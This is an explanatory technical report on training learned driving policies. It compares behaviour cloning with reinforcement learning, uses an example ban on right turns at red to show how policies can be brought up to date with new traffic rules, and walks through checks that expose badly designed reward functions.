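# Reward Design for Learned Driving: Going Beyond Human Demonstrations and Keeping Up with Changing Traffic Rules

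## How a learned driver gets its objective, and what happens when the rules change

An automated vehicle needs a procedure that turns sensor readings into steering, acceleration and braking. Engineers long wrote that procedure by hand. A learned driver replaces much of it with a *policy*, a function that maps what the vehicle observes to what it does next. The policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the numbers inside it to improve its driving according to an objective, a measure of better and worse driving. Developers usually get this objective in one of two ways. They can record people driving and judge the policy by how closely it matches what those people did, or they can write a rule that gives points for each moment of driving and train the policy to collect as many points as possible.

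A recording of human driving preserves the traffic law and customs of the day it was made. When the law changes, developers can edit a written rule, provided they know how to express the new law and how to get an already trained policy to follow it.

### Policies, logs and demonstrations

In the simulator CARLA (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017), the policy receives an observation at every time step and returns an action. The observation consists of camera images, perhaps with speed and a GPS reading, and the action is three numbers for steering, throttle and brake. A route planner also gives the policy a coarse command such as "turn right at the next intersection". Other policies return a path instead, typically a list of positions and headings for the next few seconds, and a separate controller works out how to steer along it.

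A *log* is a recording of a real drive, with the positions of the vehicle and of other road users. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) presents nuPlan, one of the largest public collections of logs, built from 1,282 hours of driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. Operators drove by hand and were told to drive naturally and safely. Software then located and tracked everything that moved around the car. It also inferred the state of the traffic lights from the traffic, treating vehicles moving through the intersection as evidence of green and vehicles slowing or standing in the approach lane as evidence of red. A moving car is weaker evidence of a green light where drivers may turn right on red.

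A *demonstration* is a stretch of human driving for a learned driver to copy. Dosovitskiy's team collected about 14 hours of demonstrations in CARLA, each entry pairing an observation and a route command with the driver's action. Demonstrations contain whatever the driver did, lawful or not. *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (2017) used simulated training data from a driver who stayed below 60 km/h and tried to avoid collisions, but ignored traffic lights and stop signs. A policy that copies this data cannot learn from it to stop at red lights.

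### Copying an action and scoring a result

*Imitation learning* trains a policy to reproduce the actions in demonstrations. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, compares the policy's action for a recorded observation with the driver's action, then adjusts the network to reduce the difference. If the driver turned the wheel ten degrees to pass a parked van and the policy turned it four, the error is six degrees. This calculation uses only the two angles and leaves out the van, traffic law and the driver's reason for turning.

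A *reward function* is a rule that gives a number to each step of driving. The one in the CARLA paper is a weighted sum of five terms. Speed and distance travelled towards the goal add to it; collision damage, overlap with the sidewalk and overlap with the opposite lane subtract from it. *Reinforcement learning* (RL) lets the policy act, scores the results with the reward function and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The quantity it maximises is the sum of the rewards over the drive, usually with later rewards discounted:

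r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the present step and γ is a number slightly below 1. With γ at 0.99 and ten steps a second, a point earned ten seconds from now counts for about 0.37 of a point.

Actor-critic methods, a family of algorithms described in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025), make an action more or less likely by comparing its result with a prediction. Alongside the policy, these methods train a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward is still to come from a given situation. After each action, the algorithm adds the reward just received to the critic's discounted estimate for the new situation, then compares the total with the critic's estimate for the old one. Suppose the critic estimates that the rest of the drive will earn 10 points. The car pulls out around a stopped bus,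 earns 1 point for progress and reaches a position worth 12 after discounting. The total of 13 is higher than the predicted 10, so the algorithm raises the probability of pulling out in similar situations. If the total had been 7, the algorithm would have lowered that probability.

This requires trial and error, including many crashes, so researchers mostly do it in simulation. The RL policy in the CARLA paper trained for 10 million steps, about 12 days of non-stop driving, and used no human driving data.

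That policy's reward also gave it no incentive to stop at a red light. None of the five reward terms concerned traffic signals, and the experiments allowed every policy to ignore the signals. Copying the driver who ran the lights leaves a similar gap, but it is fixed differently. A developer can add a sixth term to the reward and train again in simulation, whereas correcting a policy that copies a driver requires someone to drive again or the developer to find another correction.

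### Open loop, closed loop and three testbeds

An *open-loop* test gives the policy a recorded moment and scores the one plan it produces. If the plan drifts towards the kerb, the score falls and the test moves on to another recorded moment. In a *closed-loop* test, the policy's actions determine what it faces next. If it drifts towards the kerb, the simulated car ends up near the kerb and the policy has to drive on from there.

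A closed-loop test must specify how the other traffic behaves. The simplest option is to replay the log, but then a recorded car will hit the policy's car from behind if the policy brakes earlier than the human did. nuPlan therefore also offers vehicles that use a car-following formula to slow down for whatever is ahead, while pedestrians and cyclists still replay their recorded paths. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced the formula with learned traffic and found that learned planners performed better, while planners built from hand-written rules lost some of their advantage, perhaps because they had benefited from how simply the simulated drivers behaved.

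Three testbeds recur in the research on learned driving:

- CARLA tests closed-loop driving through artificial towns, with simulated cameras; Bench2Drive, a benchmark that runs on it, has 220 routes covering 44 kinds of interactive scenario, according to *SparseDriveV2* (2026).
- nuPlan tests planning in situations from real logs, in open or closed loop.
- NAVSIM tests a single four-second plan, which the policy makes from real sensor data while all other traffic follows its recorded path.

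NAVSIM's developers call it a middle ground because it simulates the plan and checks the outcome instead of measuring the plan's distance from the human's path. It is open loop as this report uses the term, since the policy plans once and never has to respond to the results. *S2Planner* (2026) likewise cautions that the score describes one plan against a fixed future and does not measure long drives among cars that react.

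That score is the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS), which combines safety, progress and comfort into a number from 0 to 1 for each scene, where higher is better. Researchers average it over all scenes and often write it as a percentage. An extended version, EPDMS, also counts compliance with traffic lights. *NAVSIM* (2024) reports that on the benchmark's selected scenes, human drivers score 95% and a car that holds its speed and heading scores 22%. The human figure is partly due to the selection, because the developers removed scenes in which the human's path scored below 0.8. Before they removed those scenes, the humans scored 91% and the constant-speed car scored 79%.

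### A ban on right turns at red

In an invented example, a North American city has always let drivers turn right at a red light after stopping fully and giving way to pedestrians and cross traffic. The city council now bans the turn at every traffic light from a set date. A company runs learned drivers in the city, and all of its logs predate the ban. In those logs, cars stop at the red light, wait for a gap and turn, and a policy cloned from them does the same. This is good driving until the ban takes effect, after which every such turn is a violation, although neither the policy nor the intersection has changed.

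Atlanta has made a similar change. Atlanta City Council's *24-O-1011* (2024) prohibits turns on red in Downtown, including Castleberry Hill, and in Midtown. The council adopted it by ten votes to three on 19 February 2024, with effect from 31 December 2025. Axios' *Politic-ATL* (2024) cites a local newspaper's count of 250 affected intersections. The real ordinance is more complicated than the invented one, because Georgia law permits turns on red by default and police can enforce the ban only where a sign prohibits the turn. The rule has also been reversed before. According to the ordinance's preamble, most of the United States banned turning on red until 1975, when the federal government pressed the states to allow it in order to save fuel.

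From 1 July 2026, California police can issue notices of noncompliance to the manufacturer when an automated vehicle violates traffic rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026).

### Four kinds of rule change

How hard it is to make a driving policy comply with a new traffic rule depends on what the rule changes, and it helps to distinguish four kinds of change.

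1. A new balance between existing aims. nuPlan's closed-loop score gives progress along the route a weight of 5 and comfort a weight of 2. Raising comfort to 4 adds no new idea of what good driving is; it only alters what the car should give up for what.
2. A new threshold. A law that already demands a gap when passing a cyclist now demands a wider one. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Road Traffic Law Adaptive Decision-making for Self-Driving Vehicles*, tried several versions of an overtaking rule. One let the car return to its lane once it was 12 metres ahead of the vehicle it had passed. Another required 18 metres, less 1.5 seconds multiplied by the difference in speed. For a car passing at 2 metres per second more than its neighbour, that makes 15 metres.
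3. A new condition built from things the vehicle already perceives. The invented ban belongs here. The vehicle already detects the colour of the light and the stop line, and it knows that its route turns right. The ban joins these facts in a way that no earlier rule did.
4. A rule about something the vehicle does not yet perceive. One of the systems in the CARLA paper sorted every pixel of the camera image into road, sidewalk, lane marking, moving object or miscellaneous fixed object. A rule that depends on the words on a sign refers to nothing in that list.

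A developer with a written reward can set a new balance or threshold by changing a number. A new condition requires a new term, which someone has to define exactly, for example by deciding whether a car that entered the intersection on yellow and finished its turn on red has broken the ban. When a rule depends on something the vehicle does not perceive, the reward is no longer the main obstacle. A simulator may have the location of every sign and subtract points accordingly, but the policy cannot respond to a sign that never reaches its input. Atlanta's version of the ban is a new condition for a vehicle that reads "No Turn on Red" signs or carries a map of them, but a perception problem for any other vehicle.

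Changes also differ in how long they last and where they apply. The British Department for Transport's *TRO-Modelling Key Concepts* covers permanent, temporary and experimental traffic orders, as well as orders for special events. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (Jian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that obligations vary between countries and between cities in one country, and that revisions take effect on specific dates, so vehicles have to switch promptly. When a rule is local, a car can need to switch within minutes. Piedmont Avenue forms the eastern edge of Atlanta's Midtown zone, and the ban no longer applies to a car that has crossed it going east.

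### Why developers often cannot record new demonstrations

Outdated recordings can't be replaced on the day a new rule takes effect, because nobody has yet driven under it. Long notice does not help much. Atlanta gave more than 22 months' notice of its ban on turning at red lights, and drivers kept turning under the old rule throughout. A company could have its staff drive as if the ban were already in force, since waiting at a red light is already legal. Their recordings would show the right behaviour for their own car, but the surrounding traffic would still follow the old rule, and drivers behind would expect the car to turn. If a new rule permits something that is currently illegal, such as driving in a bus lane, practising it on public roads beforehand would be an offence.

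Recording is also slow and expensive. Dosovitskiy and colleagues noted that even one instrumented car requires significant money and labour, and captures far too few of the rare situations a policy must handle. nuPlan has more than 200 terabytes of sensor data but still excludes night and heavy rain, which would have degraded the automatic labelling. Liu and colleagues argue that retraining a model for each version of the law would also cost too much and could leave vehicles idle in the meantime, but they give no figures.

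Even recordings made after a rule changes may not show drivers following it. Atlanta's ban took effect at the end of 2025, but the signs went up only in the run-up to the 2026 World Cup, WSB-TV reported, and some people there doubted that signs alone would change how drivers behave. Logs from the first months of such a ban could consist largely of the turns it was meant to stop, and a policy cloned from them would keep making those turns.

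Some rules expire before anyone could collect enough driving data under them to train on. Liu and colleagues call retraining potentially "worthless" for temporary traffic control, such as the lanes that Beijing reserved for the 2022 Winter Olympics. The text of such a rule, however, is available from the start, sometimes in a form that software can read. The British government's *Digital traffic regulation orders* describes a central store of machine-readable orders and lists automated vehicles among its uses.

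## What copying human drivers cannot teach

Newer recordings would solve only part of the problem, because several limits of cloning come from the method rather than the age of the data. Cloning does have advantages. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) points out that people can often easily demonstrate a task for which they would struggle to write a reward, and that imitation usually trains more stably than RL.

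### The cloning loss

Suppose the demonstrations contain N recorded moments. At moment i the vehicle observed sᵢ and the driver took action aᵢ. The policy π gives each possible action a probability, and cloning adjusts the policy to make this number, the loss, as small as possible:

L(π) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

The loss is zero if the policy gives probability 1 to every recorded action, and it grows without limit as the probability of any recorded action approaches zero. In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) trained a clone with this loss after dividing steering and acceleration into 217 combinations. Policies that output a single path or steering angle often minimise the squared distance from the driver's choice instead.

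Logarithmic loss and squared error lead to different policies when drivers disagree. If 80% of drivers go and 20% wait in the same situation, logarithmic loss is lowest when the policy goes with probability 0.8. Squared error is lowest when the policy outputs the average of the recorded actions, which may be an action no driver took. If half the drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average path runs into the obstacle.

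Every term in either loss concerns a moment that a human driver reached, and no term depends on what happened afterwards.

### How small errors add up

A clone that steers slightly wrong ends up somewhere the human would not have been, where its training data is thinner and its next error more likely. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting cost can grow with the square of the length of the drive. Let a drive last T steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and let J be the expected total cost. Let ε be the probability that the policy's action differs from the human's, averaged over the situations in human drives. With π* standing for the human driver, the bound is

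J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

To see why, suppose the human drives the first part of the route and then hands over to the policy. Moving the handover from before the first step to after the last, one step at a time, turns a route driven entirely by the policy into one driven entirely by the human. Each move changes who acts at a single step, so the difference between the policy's cost and the human's is the sum of T such changes. The human has driven up to the step in question, so the policy departs from the human's action there with probability ε on average. At worst, a departure makes every remaining step cost 1, which adds at most T. Each of the T changes therefore adds at most εT on average, for a total of at most T²ε.

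For a 30-second drive at ten steps a second, with one departure per 1,000 steps, the bound on the extra cost is 90. For a one-minute drive it is 360, although only 0.6 departures would be expected if mistakes had no effect on later steps. This is a worst case, but Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that some problems do produce quadratic growth.

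Theorists disagree about how far this pessimism applies to driving. Foster and colleagues proved that the worst case grows only in proportion to T if training uses the logarithmic loss, the same network acts at every step, the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and the policy can represent that expert. Human drivers vary in what they do, and with such experts the quadratic growth can return. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) gives a still worse result for actions on a continuous scale, such as steering angles, where the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task even in a physically stable system. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), the more hopeful proofs rely on a kind of closeness to the expert that is infeasible with continuous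 actions. Both 2025 papers propose better data as a remedy, and *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* finds that expert data with good coverage avoids the compounding.

### DAgger and the expert it needs

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's method, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), adds the missing situations to the training data. Developers first train a policy to imitate the expert. They then let the policy drive, record the situations it gets into and ask the expert for the right action in each one. They add these examples to the data, train a new policy on all of it, and repeat.

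If ε now stands for the error rate in situations that the policy itself reaches, the bound becomes

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Suppose the expert can always put a mistake right at a cost of 5. At the same error rate, the bound for the one-minute drive falls from 360 to 3. If a mistake leads to a crash that nobody can undo, however, u can be as large as T and the improvement disappears.

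Ross and colleagues tried DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. A human player supplied the correct steering. Ordinary cloning did not improve with more laps, because the laps were very similar and did not help the clone learn to recover from its own mistakes. DAgger added one lap of about 1,000 moments per round, and after 15 rounds its policy never fell off.

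DAgger needs an expert who can judge situations that the expert did not create. For a road vehicle, someone must either let an imperfect policy drive into dangerous situations or simulate them, and then say what the car should have done. An expert who knew about the ban on right turns at red would answer "wait" at every red light, so DAgger could teach the new rule. But those answers are effectively new demonstrations, and the old turns would stay in the accumulated data unless someone removed them.

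### What the logs leave out

A driving log shows only the result of the action the driver took. If the driver brakes early behind a van, the log does not show how late the car could have braked safely. Competent drivers also avoid most of the situations where a model trained to copy them would need the most guidance, so the logs contain few recoveries and near-crashes.

Lu and colleagues at Waymo and Google measured the effect of this rarity in 2022. They split more than 100,000 miles of San Francisco driving into ten-second segments and ranked them by difficulty, using a separate model to estimate how likely an in-house planner was to have a collision or near miss on each one in simulation. A segment counted as a failure if the car hit something or left the road. A clone trained on all the data failed on 4.35% of test segments overall and 9.74% of the hardest 1%. Training on only the hardest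 tenth of the data cut the failure rate on the hardest 1% to 5.79%, so better data selection prevented some of these failures without any reward.

The team then added a reward with just two penalties, one for coming within a metre of another vehicle and one for coming that close to the road edge. Their method, BC-SAC, maximises the discounted reward plus a weighted cloning term. They compared it with cloning, with RL alone and with MGAIL, an imitation method that lets the policy drive in simulation during training. All the results below come from training on the hardest tenth.

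| Method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all segments | Distance covered, relative to the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98.1% |
| MGAIL | 4.21% | 2.45% | 96.6% |
| RL alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71.1% |
| BC-SAC | 2.59% | 2.81% | 87.6% |

The paper's headline figure, a 38% reduction in failures, compares BC-SAC with MGAIL on the hardest 1% of segments. Across all segments, MGAIL failed slightly less often and covered more of the route. BC-SAC's reward did not include progress, so it did not penalize slow driving. Adding a small progress term later recovered much of the distance without a major loss of safety. The simulator also affected the result. In a sample of 40 failures from each method, Lu and colleagues found that a replayed car had run into the policy's car in 15 of BC-SAC's failures and 6 of MGAIL's.

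Routes in that test lasted ten seconds. *CLEAR* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used longest6 v2, a CARLA benchmark whose 36 routes are one to two kilometres long and contain between 5 and 21 dangerous situations each. None of the five imitation-trained policies it compared completed any route successfully, and the best covered 21% of the distance on average. *CLEAR* then kept the imitation-trained model fixed and used RL to train a small addition that shifts the model's planned path sideways and changes its target speed. After 100 million samples, the best version succeeded on a quarter of the routes and covered 47% of the distance.

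RL did not always help. With 10 million samples and smaller batches, the success rate stayed at zero, and a competing policy trained with both imitation and RL also failed every route. RL made almost no difference on Bench2Drive, where routes average 150 metres and contain one situation each. SimLingo, an imitation policy, succeeded on 67.3% of routes, and the CLEAR version with the same underlying model succeeded on 68.2%.

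Simple multiplication gives a success rate close to the zero seen on long routes, so that zero does not prove that errors compound. A policy that handles 67% of separate situations would get through five in a row about 14% of the time and 21 in a row about 0.02% of the time, even if no mistake ever affected a later one. But the same multiplication predicts almost no gain from RL, and the gain was large, so performance on long routes depends on something that short routes do not measure. Recovery from the policy's own errors is a plausible candidate, although the two benchmarks also differ in their traffic and their mix of situations. The demonstrations came from the simulator, so the result is evidence about copying as a method, and little can be learned from it about the faults of human drivers.

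In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) tested recovery more directly. They first trained a teacher by self-play, a form of RL in which copies of one policy drive the other vehicles. The teacher received the exact positions of lanes and vehicles and practised for 25 billion steps. A student policy, which saw only simple rendered images, then drove every vehicle in the simulation while the teacher supplied a path from each situation the student reached. This is DAgger with a trained policy in place of the human expert, so labelling requires only computing time. Finally, the researchers adapted the student's image processing to real cameras. The student never copied a human path, although the starting scenes and each vehicle's destination came from nuPlan's logs.

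The test, NAVSIM-v2, first scores a plan that starts from the car's recorded position, then plans that start from positions shifted away from it. Rowe's team compared cloned and self-play versions of two planners. DrivoR-Reg outputs one path, while DrivoR proposes 64 and picks the one with the highest predicted score.

| Planner and training | Recorded positions | Shifted positions |
|---|---|---|
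| DrivoR-Reg, cloned | 65.2 | 38.4 |
| DrivoR-Reg, self-play | 60.9 | 45.5 |
| DrivoR, cloned | 80.9 | 59.4 |
| DrivoR, self-play | 77.8 | 63.5 |
| DrivoR, cloned with added recovery data | 84.2 | 64.6 |

The clones did better where people had driven than where they had not. But the last row shows that developers can fill this gap by adding simulated examples of recovery, while still copying human paths. The paths in those examples were selected for scoring well on the benchmark's own measure, so the choice of data introduced a reward.

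Cloning and self-play differed here in the teacher, the simulator and the amount of data, as well as in the situations they covered. Rowe and colleagues therefore ran a closer comparison, training DrivoR-Reg in three ways in their own simulator and testing it closed loop in HUGSIM, which reconstructs real scenes. Cloning scored 18.6, DAgger with one learning vehicle 30.1 and self-play DAgger 33.2, so most of the gain came from training on situations the policy had got itself into. In HUGSIM's hardest tier, however, the ordinary DrivoR clone scored 32.5 and the self-play version 21.6. The researchers attribute this to the clone's speed, which let it outrun aggressive cars that the self-play policy stopped for. Across all tiers, the clone's collisions happened at 5.3 metres per second on average, compared with just under 2 for the self-play policy.

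### Copied faults

Better coverage does not correct faults that most drivers share. Suppose 70 of 100 recorded drivers roll through a stop sign and 30 stop. A policy that reproduces those proportions has a cross-entropy loss of 0.61. A policy that stops 99% of the time has a loss of 3.23, so training would push it towards rolling through more often. The loss depends on how closely the policy matches the recorded drivers, regardless of which behaviour is legal.

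Lu and colleagues suspected that MGAIL had a related weakness. Without an explicit penalty for collisions, an imitation method may be insensitive to a slight one in otherwise realistic driving. Of the 40 MGAIL failures they sorted, 16 were small sideways scrapes, compared with eight for BC-SAC. Copying also passes on good habits, which is one reason to keep human data as a source of norms. BC-SAC had no reward for obeying traffic rules and learned what obedience it had from the demonstrations.

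### Can a clone drive better than its teachers?

The theory does not establish that imitation is capped at human level, though researchers sometimes describe it that way. The guarantees that Foster and colleagues study limit how far a clone falls short of its expert, without assuming that the expert is good. They don't rule out a clone that does better than its expert, and there are at least three ways a clone could outperform the average driver it copies.

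Averaging can remove noise. If drivers aim for the middle of the lane but wander 20 centimetres to either side, a clone trained on squared error learns to stay in the middle more steadily than they do. With the logarithmic loss, a developer can get a similar effect by having the clone always take its most probable action. If each driver makes the right choice 80% of the time, the clone then makes it every time. But this works only when the errors are scattered and the right action is the most common one. At the stop sign above, always taking the most probable action would raise the violation rate from 70% to 100%.

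Developers can also copy only the good driving. Before training their student, Rowe and colleagues discarded any path from the teacher that led to a collision or left the road. Filtering human logs this way could produce a clone that drives better than the average driver in them, provided enough good examples remain. But filtering requires a standard for good driving, which has to come from outside the recordings.

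Data from more drivers can help when their experience differs. If some drivers know roundabouts and others know narrow streets, one clone can learn both and handle each better than the drivers unfamiliar with it. More recordings of the same habits make the clone imitate those habits more accurately but don't improve its driving, as the kart laps showed.

None of this helps when the right action is missing from the data, or when most drivers get it wrong and nobody has labelled the drivers who get it right. A cloned policy may still do the right thing in a new situation by generalising from similar ones, but the loss does not favour that action. Training by reward without human trajectories, as DriveZero does, makes the policy depend on the reward instead of on what people happened to do.

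### Deleting the turns that became illegal

The company could respond to the hypothetical ban on right turns at red by deleting every such turn from its logs and cloning the driving that is left. Suppose the logs contain 10,000 approaches to a red light by drivers who wanted to turn right. In 8,000 of them, the driver turned at red, which was legal at the time. In the other 2,000, the driver waited for green, 1,900 times because traffic or pedestrians never left a gap and 100 times even though the way was clear.

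A clone trained on all 10,000 approaches turns at red about 80% of the time. After the deletion, only the 2,000 waits remain. All of them fit the rule "wait while the light is red", but 1,900 also fit the habit "wait while something is in the way". Only the other 100, or 5% of what remains, distinguish the rule from the habit. The rest of the logs are more consistent with the habit, since drivers at stop signs go as soon as the way is clear.

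A clone that learned to wait only for traffic would therefore appear correct in 95% of the remaining approaches. On the road after the ban, the way would still be clear at some point in 8,100 of every 10,000 approaches, and the clone would turn illegally in all 8,100. The deletion would have raised its rate of turning at red from 80% to 81%.

This outcome is not certain. A network that fitted all 2,000 examples might learn to wait at every red light. It might instead fit the last 100 through a coincidental pattern in the recordings, for instance if most of those drivers were stuck behind another waiting car. Lu and colleagues count such spurious correlations among the known weaknesses of open-loop imitation.

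The deleted approaches were also the company's best record of red lights where the way was clear to turn. If the company kept them and changed the recorded action from "turn" to "wait", it would have 8,100 examples, instead of 100, that separate the rule from the habit. Someone would first have to write the new rule in a form that identifies which actions to change.

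## Writing a reward function for driving and checking it before training

A city council can ban right turns on red in one sentence. To train a driving policy to follow the ban, a developer has to decide what to measure, how many points each measurement is worth, and how to weigh those points against the points for everything else the car should do.

### Attributes and weights

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, call the quantities that a reward function measures its attributes. Their list for driving includes progress, journey time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle and the experience of passengers, along with effects on people outside the car. Developers usually combine attributes in a weighted sum, so that the reward for one step is

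r = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

where φ₁ is the value of the first attribute at that step and w₁ is the number of points it earns per unit. In the CARLA reward of Dosovitskiy and colleagues, a metre of progress earns 1 point and each km/h of extra speed earns 0.05. Moving entirely onto the sidewalk or into the opposite lane costs 2 points. Total collision damage costs 0.00002 points, as much as losing a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. A collision also ends the drive, so the policy loses whatever it could still have earned, and most of the deterrent comes from that.

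Even progress is hard to define well. If a developer measures it as the share of the route completed, a taxi service that always drops its passengers halfway scores the same on average as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start, though Knox and colleagues would rather use the second.

The penalty for breaking the law is even harder to set. A developer could base it on what a human driver would suffer for the same offence, but there is no obvious way to convert fines, hours spent with police and courts, and sometimes imprisonment into a common unit. This penalty would also leave out the harm to other people. Adding that harm could count some of it twice, since the collision penalty may already include it.

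Knox and colleagues suggest expressing all attributes in money so that developers can add them up without inventing weights. Some of these figures already exist. For example, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, which puts a price on small reductions in the risk of death.

### A finite penalty is a price

Suppose the reward for the city with the new ban gives 1 point for each second saved and subtracts 25 points for turning right on red. A car reaches the light with t seconds of red remaining and a safe gap in the traffic. Turning at once saves t seconds, for a net gain of t − 25 points. Ignoring discounting, a policy that maximises its total reward will therefore make the banned turn whenever there is a safe gap and more than 25 seconds of red remain. If the light stays red for 60 seconds and cars arrive evenly throughout, the policy will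 break the ban in 58% of the arrivals that find a gap.

A penalty of 61 would prevent the turn at this light, but not at one that stays red for 90 seconds. If the penalty is a finite term in a weighted sum, the policy will make the turn whenever it saves enough time. Such trade-offs are sensible for comfort or fuel, where people do accept a little less of one thing for more of another, but the council meant to prohibit the turn however much time it saves.

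How the developer counts violations also affects the size of the penalty. If the policy loses 1 point for every tenth of a second it spends past the stop line while the light is red, it loses 30 points for a three-second turn. The policy can then reduce the penalty by turning faster, which makes the illegal turn more dangerous.

A developer can also multiply attributes instead of adding them. For example, the reward function could multiply the points for the whole drive by 1 if the car broke no law and by 0 if it did. An illegal turn that would have raised the total from 100 points to 140 now reduces it to 0. But once the car has broken the law, further violations don't lower its reward, so the policy has no incentive to obey for the rest of the route. The policy may also still risk breaking the law to earn more points. Suppose a car approaching a yellow light would earn 100 points for the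 drive if it stopped and 115 if it hurried through legally, but hurrying carries a 10% chance of crossing on red. Hurrying earns 0.9 × 115 = 103.5 points on average, so the policy takes the risk.

With a strict priority, the developer compares two drives by their violations first and looks at time only if the violations are equal. Saving time can then never justify the turn. However, a car at a light stuck on red would wait forever unless a higher-priority rule released it. When outcomes are uncertain, an action that lowers the chance of a violation by one in a billion wins no matter how much time it takes, so a workable priority has to ignore very small differences. Formal rankings of traffic rules develop this idea much further.

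A constraint sets a limit instead. The developer might ask for the fastest policy that turns illegally at no more than one red light in 10,000. The developer then doesn't have to decide how many seconds a violation is worth, but the policy gains nothing from staying further below the limit. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, kept hard constraints out of their reward partly because drivers sometimes have good reason to break them, such as braking hard at the sight of an accident despite the discomfort.

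### Rewarding a habit instead of a result

Knox and colleagues developed eight checks for finding mistakes in reward functions and applied them to 19 papers on RL for driving published between 2017 and 2020. They studied ten of the papers in detail, usually with help from the people who wrote them. Failing any of the first four checks reveals a fault in the reward, while failing any of the other four is a warning. A developer can do most of the checks by hand before training.

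The first check is for unsafe *reward shaping*. Shaping adds a second reward to the true one to guide the policy while it learns. A policy that starts by steering at random may never reach its destination, so developers are tempted to reward habits that usually go with good driving. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 papers used shaping of this kind. The rewarded habits included staying near the centre of the lane, steering straight, overtaking and not changing lanes.

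Each of these can be wrong in some situation. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably. In one of the papers, on a racing game, the reward favoured the centre of the track, and the researchers acknowledged that this kept their cars off the best racing line.

Some forms of shaping speed up learning without changing which policy is best. One of them gives every situation s a potential Φ(s), such as minus the distance to the destination, and adds this to the reward for each step:

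γΦ(next situation) − Φ(present situation)

When these terms are discounted and summed over a drive, everything cancels except the first and last potentials, so a car gains nothing by driving in a circle. If the developer sets the potential of every final situation to zero, all drives from the same starting point receive the same total from shaping, so shaping doesn't change their ranking. Eight of the 13 papers were among the ten that Knox and colleagues studied closely, and none of those eight described its true reward separately from its shaping reward or discussed this kind of guarantee.

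### Crashing halfway or staying parked

For the second check, a developer picks two drives, one of which people would agree is better, and calculates whether the reward function gives that one the higher total. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Nine of the ten papers gave enough information for the comparison, and seven of the nine reward functions gave the drive that crashed the higher total.

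| Reward function | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| CIRL, a method that combines imitation and RL | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Implicit affordances, a camera-based urban driver | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Crossing an intersection with a blocked view | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

The first three rows fail the check and the last one passes. In the rows that fail, even a drive certain to end in a crash scores better than not setting out, which matters when the car cannot be sure of arriving. Failing does not mean that a policy will learn to crash on purpose, because arriving safely earns about twice as much as crashing halfway.

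The same method shows that the 25-point penalty for turning at red is too small. A car that waits through a 60-second red light loses 60 points for the delay, while a car that turns immediately loses 25. The reward therefore ranks the illegal drive above the legal one, and the developer can see this without training a policy.

### How many crashes a reward will accept

Passing the second check shows only that a certain crash is worse than staying parked. The third check asks how much risk of a crash the reward makes worthwhile. Let G be the total reward for a drive, and suppose a policy arrives safely with probability p and otherwise crashes halfway. Driving and staying parked are equally good when

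G(parked) = p × G(arrive) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

which gives

p = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(arrive) − G(crash))

This value of p is the *indifference point*. With any higher chance of arriving, the reward favours driving.

Take a 1 km route on which a safe arrival earns 100 points, a crash halfway leaves the car with −50 and staying parked earns 0. Then p = 50/150, or 1/3. The policy breaks even with one safe arrival for every two crashes. For each crash there is half a successful trip, which adds 0.5 km, plus the 0.5 km driven before the crash. This reward therefore accepts one crash per kilometre. In general,

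kilometres per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × length of the route

To accept no more than one crash per million kilometres on the same route, the developer needs p/(1 − p) to equal 999,999.5. Because staying parked earns 0, p/(1 − p) is the loss from a crash divided by the gain from arriving, so G(crash) must be −99,999,950. If the car still earns 50 points for the first half of the route, the penalty for the crash itself is 100 million points, compared with 100 in the original example.

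If progress adds b points per kilometre, a crash subtracts C points and staying parked scores zero, the break-even distance is C/b kilometres per crash. A developer who knows what accident rate people would tolerate can use this formula to set the penalty.

Knox and colleagues compared the break-even points of the published rewards with the rate of police-reported collisions among American drivers aged 16 and 17, the age group that crashes most often per kilometre. They multiplied that rate by 37 to estimate the rate for a drunk driver of the same age. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than the drunk teenager's. The strictest, from LeTS-Drive, a system for driving among pedestrians, broke even at one crash every 1.02 km, about 2,000 times the drunk teenager's crash rate. The reward for crossing an intersection, which had passed the second check, broke even at one crash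 every 0.11 km.

Knox and colleagues had to assume some speeds and route lengths, but reasonable changes to those assumptions would not close a 2,000-fold gap. One of the nine rewards was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards do not apply. The papers are also several years old, so the figures do not measure how much reward functions have improved since.

### Would a large penalty teach the car not to move?

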